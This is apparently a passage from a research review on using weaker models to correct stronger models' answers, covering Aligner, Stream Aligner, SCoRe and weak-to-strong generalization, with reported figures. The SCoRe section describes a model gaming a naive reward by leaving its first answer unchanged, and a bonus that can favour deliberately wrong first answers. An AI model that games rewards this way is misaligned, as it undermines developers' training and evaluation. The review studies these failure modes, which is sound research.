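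Marking errors isn't enough to prevent unnecessary edits if the editor can still rewrite everything. Kanojia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the quality scores and, in one version, also marked the passages suspected of containing errors. The model rewrote more than 99% of the documents in both versions, and it removed slightly more of the original content when the passages were marked. They suggest that marking a passage can lead a model to correct text that was already right.

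Software can enforce the limit while the editor is writing. Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin*, used word-by-word quality estimates to guide the editor's output. This reduced the translation edit rate by 0.65 points for German, 1.86 for Hindi and 1.44 for Marathi, compared with the same editors without the estimates. In an example from *Confident but Wrong* (2026), one editor changed a correct translation from "must buy" to "will buy", while a version with restricted output left it unchanged.

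Limits on editing do harm when they preserve errors. Farooq and Kanojia also tried a method that favoured new translations containing the main words of the rejected one. It lowered BLEU by almost a point because it kept some of the errors that had triggered the correction. Small edits are also a poor fit for an answer whose whole approach is wrong, and they can leave one paragraph or function inconsistent with another.

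An editor can also present its changes as suggestions and leave the original in place until someone accepts them. This makes a wrong edit easy to reject, but a person has to read it first. If the author is strong, most suggestions may be false alarms, and people may start to accept or ignore them without checking.

Pointing out possible errors doesn't guarantee better work, even from experts. In *QE4PE* (2025), professional translators edited machine translations with likely errors highlighted in different ways or not at all. Quality ratings were similar before and after editing across the subjects and languages tested. The drafts may already have been good, leaving the translators little to improve.

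### Asking the stronger model instead

If one model is clearly stronger, it may be best to have it answer alone. On GPQA's science questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.9% alone and 87.4% when Ning and colleagues had it review GPT-4o-mini's drafts. The five-question difference could be chance, but the drafts added cost with no sign of a benefit. In the other pair, GPT-5-mini scored 76.3% alone and 79.3% when reviewing drafts by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

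Gemini solved far more programming problems when reviewing GPT-4o-mini's programs than with the plain prompt, but it solved even more with an empty stub. A developer should therefore try a better prompt for the stronger model before adding another model.

When a gate flags an answer as doubtful, a system can ask the model that wrote it to start again, or pass the question to a stronger model, instead of sending the answer to a weaker editor. *Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?* (Padmanabhan, 2025) describes a method that won a translation-correction contest. The method chose among several new translations instead of editing the original.

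Sending every question to the stronger model means losing those that only the weaker model can answer, which averaged 7.5% of all questions in Zhang and Shrestha's 48 pairs. It also requires knowing which model is stronger for the task. Kanojia and colleagues' selector used automatic scores to choose among seven translation models. Human judges rated its choices on par with the best systems when it picked a leading commercial model, and up to 17 points behind when it didn't. The gap may partly reflect harder languages, but using a leading model by default might have worked better than trusting the scores.

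## Training correctors to leave good answers alone

A gate can keep a weaker editor away from most good answers, but some will still reach it. Whether the editor leaves those alone depends partly on its training. If every draft in the training data contains a mistake, the editor is likely to treat every new draft as faulty too. Developers have tried to prevent this by including drafts that need no change and by rewarding the editor according to how its changes affect the answer.

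### Learning to copy first

Aligner, the small corrector from 2024, is an early example of including unchanged drafts in the training data. Ji and colleagues collected about 27,000 questions and had open-weight models with 7 to 33 billion parameters answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles, leaving an answer alone if it already followed them.

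The corrector's training began with a warm-up, in which it received a question and an answer and had to reproduce the answer exactly. It then received questions with original answers and had to produce the revised versions. In both steps, training reduced the loss

loss = −log μ(C | Q, A)

where μ is the probability that the corrector gives to the target text C after reading the question Q and the answer A. During the warm-up, C is the same as A. A model that can already copy has to learn only how a revision differs from its draft, which is easier than learning to answer the question. This is why Ji and colleagues expected a small model to be enough.

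They tried warm-ups using 2% to 50% of the training data and found that copying first improved the final results, though the best amount was hard to determine. The tests measured how helpful and harmless the corrected answers were, but not how many good answers were preserved, so the results are only indirect evidence that the warm-up teaches the corrector to leave good answers alone.

Ji and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside a 7-billion-parameter corrector that distinguished copying from correcting. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed the amount of rewriting almost in proportion, from near-exact copying to heavy revision. A developer might be able to make a corrector more cautious by adjusting the pattern, but the experiment measured how much text changed, not whether the changes were right.

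### Better tone without better facts

Ji and colleagues trained correctors of three sizes and tested them on answers from 11 models. They scored helpfulness and harmlessness as the share of comparisons the corrected answer won minus the share it lost. By this measure, the 7-billion-parameter corrector improved GPT-4's helpfulness by 17.5% and its harmlessness by 26.9%.

The results were very different on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat false beliefs. The table shows the change for six of the models that wrote the original answers.

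| Author | 2B corrector | 7B corrector | 13B corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.7% | 0.0% | +0.5% |
| Claude 2 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +0.5% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +10.8% | +9.1% | +10.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | +7.6% | +2.7% | +7.1% |
| Alpaca-7B | +10.0% | +11.8% | +16.9% |

If these figures are shares of the 817 questions, GPT-4 lost a net four, ten and two correct answers. That is too few to show that the correctors made it less truthful. In a separate comparison of judges, the smallest corrector raised the honesty of GPT-4's answers by 0.9% when GPT-4 was the judge and by 1.1% when people were. Whether the change was a gain or a loss therefore depends on how the researchers measured it.

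The contrast between authors is better evidence. Alpaca-7B gained at least 10% from every corrector, while the three strongest authors barely changed. This fits the break-even formula, because a weak author leaves more errors to repair. But the author's size doesn't fully explain the gains, since Llama2-70B-Chat gained about as much as Alpaca-7B from the smallest corrector.

A weaker editor can improve tone or safety more easily than facts because improving tone or safety doesn't require knowledge the author lacks. GPT-4 often refused risky requests without explanation, and the corrector could add a warning or some useful information. GPT-4's answers were about 60% longer on average after correction. But to fix a factual error, the corrector needs the right answer and has to detect that GPT-4's is wrong.

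One of Ji and colleagues' examples shows how a kinder answer can be less careful. A user was proud of building a shelf from odd parts. Llama2-70B-Chat congratulated the user and offered help with any concerns about stability or durability. The largest corrector copied the congratulations word for word but replaced the mention of stability with an unfounded assurance: "I'm sure your shelf will be sturdy and functional".

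### Correcting one sentence at a time

If a corrector sees only the finished answer, the model that wrote it can't build on the corrections. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by correcting each sentence as it is written. The large model writes a sentence, the small model copies or rewrites it, and the large model continues from the result. The models that prepared the training data were told to rewrite bad sentences, improve neutral ones and keep good ones.

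With this method, a corrector with 8 billion parameters improved Llama3-70B-Instruct's performance on competition mathematics by 3.5%. A 70-billion-parameter corrector did little better, with a gain of 3.6% after 15 sentences and up to 4.1% over the next five. Size may have mattered little because the author model still did most of the reasoning, so a small corrector could catch a slip without having to finish the solution.

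The method also has a risk that Aligner doesn't. If the corrector spoils an early step, the author will build the rest of the solution on the mistake. The 3.5% is a net gain, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

### How many correct drafts to include

A model trained on too many examples of copying an answer unchanged can learn never to edit. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash in different ways and had each version revise its own solutions to 500 competition mathematics problems. They reported changes in correctness as shares of all problems, which the table converts to harm and recovery rates.

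| Training | First accuracy | Accuracy after revision | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| The model's own successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| Successful repairs plus correct drafts | 53.6% | 54.0% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Wrong drafts paired with right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 6.9% | 11.3% |
| Wrong–right pairs plus correct drafts | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
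| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% |

Kumar and colleagues found that training a model only on successful repairs made it no less likely to damage correct answers. Adding correct drafts to the training set cut the share of correct answers it made wrong from 35.4% to 4.1%, but also halved the share of wrong answers it fixed. When they added correct drafts to a second training set, the model no longer made any correct answers wrong, but it also no longer fixed any wrong ones.

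The right mix therefore depends on the rest of the training. *Generate Then Correct* (2026) trains a corrector for a system that extracts opinions from text. It has separate weights for correct and faulty drafts, which are equal by default. Raising the weight on correct drafts should make the corrector more cautious without new data.

In *GGC*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) varied the mix of right and wrong drafts used to train a corrector. One small model translated questions about films into database queries, a gate flagged doubtful queries, and a second small model corrected them. The first model's queries were right 90.2% of the time. When a fifth of the corrector's training drafts were already right, sending it only the flagged queries raised accuracy to 98.3%, but sending it every query raised accuracy to just 92.3%.

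These figures imply that the corrector spoiled about 7% of the correct queries when it received all of them. Its training prompt may have contributed, because it included an instruction to return the original if the corrector wasn't confident, but also a statement that a gate had already flagged the query as needing fixing.

With the gate in place, accuracy was 98.27% when the corrector trained only on faulty drafts and 98.80% when 80% of its training drafts were correct. Yang and colleagues suggest that the correct drafts discouraged needless rewriting. That can explain only about half of the 0.53-point gain, because the gate wrongly flagged correct answers on only 0.28% of all queries. The rest must have come from better repairs, perhaps because the training set was five times as large.

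### SCoRe and the reward for progress

SCoRe, the method in the last row of Kumar and colleagues' table, uses reinforcement learning instead of giving the model examples to imitate. The model tries many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The rewards are based on an answer key, but the model revises without one after training.

Simply rewarding correct answers on both attempts didn't work. The model learned to give the best first answer it could and then leave it alone, which earned as much on the training problems as learning to revise. SCoRe tries to avoid this with two stages:

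1. The model earns a reward for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can therefore raise its reward only by revising better.
2. The model earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus for progress between them.

If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward in the second stage is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

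Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1. The table uses α = 2 as an illustration and omits a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

After this training, the model changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.4% of all problems, down from 15.8%. As a share of initially correct answers, the rate fell from 30.0% to 2.3%. The model's break-even accuracy rose from 24% to about 86%, though the second figure is uncertain because it depends on seven spoiled answers and 29 repaired ones. Both parts of the method helped, as revision improved accuracy by 4.4 points with the full method, 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage.

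The bonus rewards a model more for fixing an error than for being right both times. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about videos, warns that rewards for improvement can make a correct first answer worth less than a wrong one. The bonus doesn't seem to have lowered SCoRe's first-answer accuracy, which was 60.0% with or without it.

A separate corrector can't exploit the bonus this way, because it doesn't write the first answer. But the bonus wouldn't make it especially careful with good drafts. With α = 2, the reward difference between keeping a right answer and spoiling it is 3, the same as between repairing a wrong answer and leaving it. This is equivalent to a weight of λ = 1. A developer who considers a spoiled answer five times as bad as a missed repair would need to build that into the reward.

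### Drafts by other authors

In SCoRe's main tests, the model revised its own answers. In another test, it revised programs written by a different model, PaLM 2, and training raised the share it repaired from 47.3% to 60.6%. All of those programs were faulty, so the test couldn't measure damage to correct ones.

In the same experiments, a model trained on pairs of wrong and right answers repaired 59.8% of PaLM 2's faulty programs, almost as many as SCoRe. But when it revised its own programs, some of which were correct, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Skill at repairing known errors is therefore poor evidence that a model will leave correct answers alone.

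Later work has not closed the gap, because it still studies models correcting their own answers. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) lists two methods from 2025, S²R, which separates checking from correcting, and ReVISE, which trains a model to verify its own work. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) counts how often trained models turn their own right answers into wrong ones.

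Some methods instead train the corrector to make changes. In *ScRPO* (2025), the correction stage uses only wrong drafts, and the prompt states that the model failed. *ManimCode* (2026) describes a reviser for programs that draw educational animations. To discourage trivial changes, the reviser gets no reward for a revision almost identical to the draft. This is reasonable if the draft needs work, and a separate review step filters out programs that seem good enough. But if that step wrongly flags a good program, the reviser has learned to change it.

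No one seems to have published a test of how a corrector trained like SCoRe handles drafts by a clearly stronger author. Evidence on whether trained correctors transfer to new authors is mixed. In *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, one corrector kept working on a larger author's drafts and did about as well as a corrector trained for that author, on tasks such as writing mathematical programs. But Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained on a fixed set of drafts got better at correcting those drafts and worse at correcting its own new ones. Yang and colleagues also caution that their corrector may need retraining if a stronger model writes the queries. A corrector that has learned to leave one author's correct answers alone should therefore be tested again whenever the author changes, and the test should include plenty of correct drafts.

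### When edited answers become training data

If a developer trains the stronger model on the edited answers, the model may learn to make the editor's mistakes even when no editor is used.

Ji and colleagues proposed such a loop as a way for weak models to help supervise strong ones. The strong model answers a question, a small Aligner corrects the answer, and the strong model trains on the correction. It can either imitate the corrected answer or learn from the pair that the correction is better than the original. The researchers hoped to repeat this over several rounds.

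The original answers in the experiment came from Alpaca-7B, even when the student had 70 billion parameters. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a large model learns from corrected versions of a small model's answers. Direct imitation improved the 70-billion-parameter student's helpfulness by 8.2% and harmlessness by 61.6%. The experiment did not test factual accuracy or what the loop does to good answers from a strong model.

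When Alpaca-7B was trained to imitate the corrected answers, its helpfulness rose by 14.0%. When it was trained to prefer them to the originals, its helpfulness fell by 38.9% with one method and 51.3% with another, although it became much less harmful. Ji and colleagues attribute the loss to cautious answers with little information. The preference methods may have exaggerated a mild tendency in the corrections.

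Training on pairs also makes an editor's restraint less useful, because when the editor returns an answer unchanged, the two versions are identical and the student learns nothing from them. If the author is 95% accurate, an editor that spoils and repairs answers at Llama-3.1-70B's BoolQ rates would spoil almost three times as many as it repaired. Of the pairs in which one version is right and the other wrong, about three-quarters would train the student to prefer the wrong one.

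### Students that outperform their teachers

A student doesn't have to copy every mistake in its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained larger models on those imperfect labels. They then calculated how much of the gap in ability the student had recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

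On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. The stronger models already had much of the ability they needed, so even a weak model's labels could show them which task to perform. They did much worse at predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer.

The students still copied some of the teacher's errors, since their rate of agreement with the teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had completed one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but finding that moment required correct labels.

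Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily because they may be much better at predicting what a human supervisor would say. To test an extreme case, they put the teacher's verdict into the question. The students then recovered only 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the same tasks without the verdict.

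### Random errors and habits

Burns and colleagues also showed that the kind of error matters as much as the number. They used simple classifiers on science questions, which let them control how easily a student could predict the teacher's mistakes. When the mistakes were easy to predict, the student was hardly better than its teacher. When they flipped labels at random, keeping the teacher's accuracy the same, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the labels contained both kinds of error, the student repeated the predictable ones but not the random ones.

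Random errors give a student no consistent pattern to learn. If an editor occasionally miscopies a digit, the wrong digits will differ between documents, and the correct ones will outnumber them. But if the editor regularly changes "may reduce" to "reduces", the student can learn to write that way too. The experiments used yes-or-no labels, so applying the results to edited prose is an inference. However, many of the changes that models make to prose, such as raising the certainty of claims, are consistent in this way.

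Collecting more edited answers helps with random errors but not with habitual ones. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, proved a version of this under simplified assumptions about how models choose between ways of answering. In their analysis, training on weak labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Having the strong model improve the weak labels first also leaves some error. They describe a procedure that would converge on the right answers, but say it may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematics.

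### Filtering what the student learns

One way to protect the student is to remove doubtful labels before training. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2024) describes a method by Guo and Yang that collects several answers from a weak model, estimates how reliable they are, and drops or downweights uncertain data. If the estimate depends on the answers agreeing, it should catch occasional errors but miss those the weak model makes consistently.

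Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead let the strong model keep its own answer when that answer was probably better than the weak model's. They trained the strong model to estimate the probability that it could answer a question. When the estimate was above 80%, they trained it on its own answer. Otherwise, they used the weak model's label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. The table shows the results when a model with 1.8 billion parameters supplied labels for one with 14 billion, on questions converted to a yes-or-no format.

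| Model | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 83.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Student, all weak labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Student, selective labels | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Student, correct labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The gains are modest but appear on all three tests. Most of them came from keeping the student's own answers. Without that step, the student scored 81.4% on CosmosQA, no better than with all the weak labels. The student's ability to judge its own knowledge also carried over from one set of questions to another, which matters because training this ability requires questions with known answers.

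For edited answers, the equivalent would be to train the strong model on its original answer when that answer was probably right, and on the edit otherwise. This would protect good answers from a weak editor, but it would also preserve the strong model's confident mistakes. Rewarding confidence can also lower accuracy. Burns and colleagues improved most of their language results by rewarding students for confidence in their own predictions. But when Lang and colleagues tried that method on BoolQ with GPT-2 as the teacher, the student's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 62.2%, below the teacher's 64.9%.

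Mistakes that several answers share are the hardest to filter out. *TRUER* (2026) describes a model that scores solutions for use in training another model. The scoring model's training gives extra weight to questions where the most common answer is wrong, or where a correct answer is in the minority. This should help with errors that a vote would keep, but it also depends on an answer key.

Edited prose rarely has an answer key, but the developer can compare thousands of edits with their originals and count which words and qualifications the editor most often adds or removes. A habit such as dropping "may" should show up in those counts, and the developer could restore the original wording before training the student on the edits.
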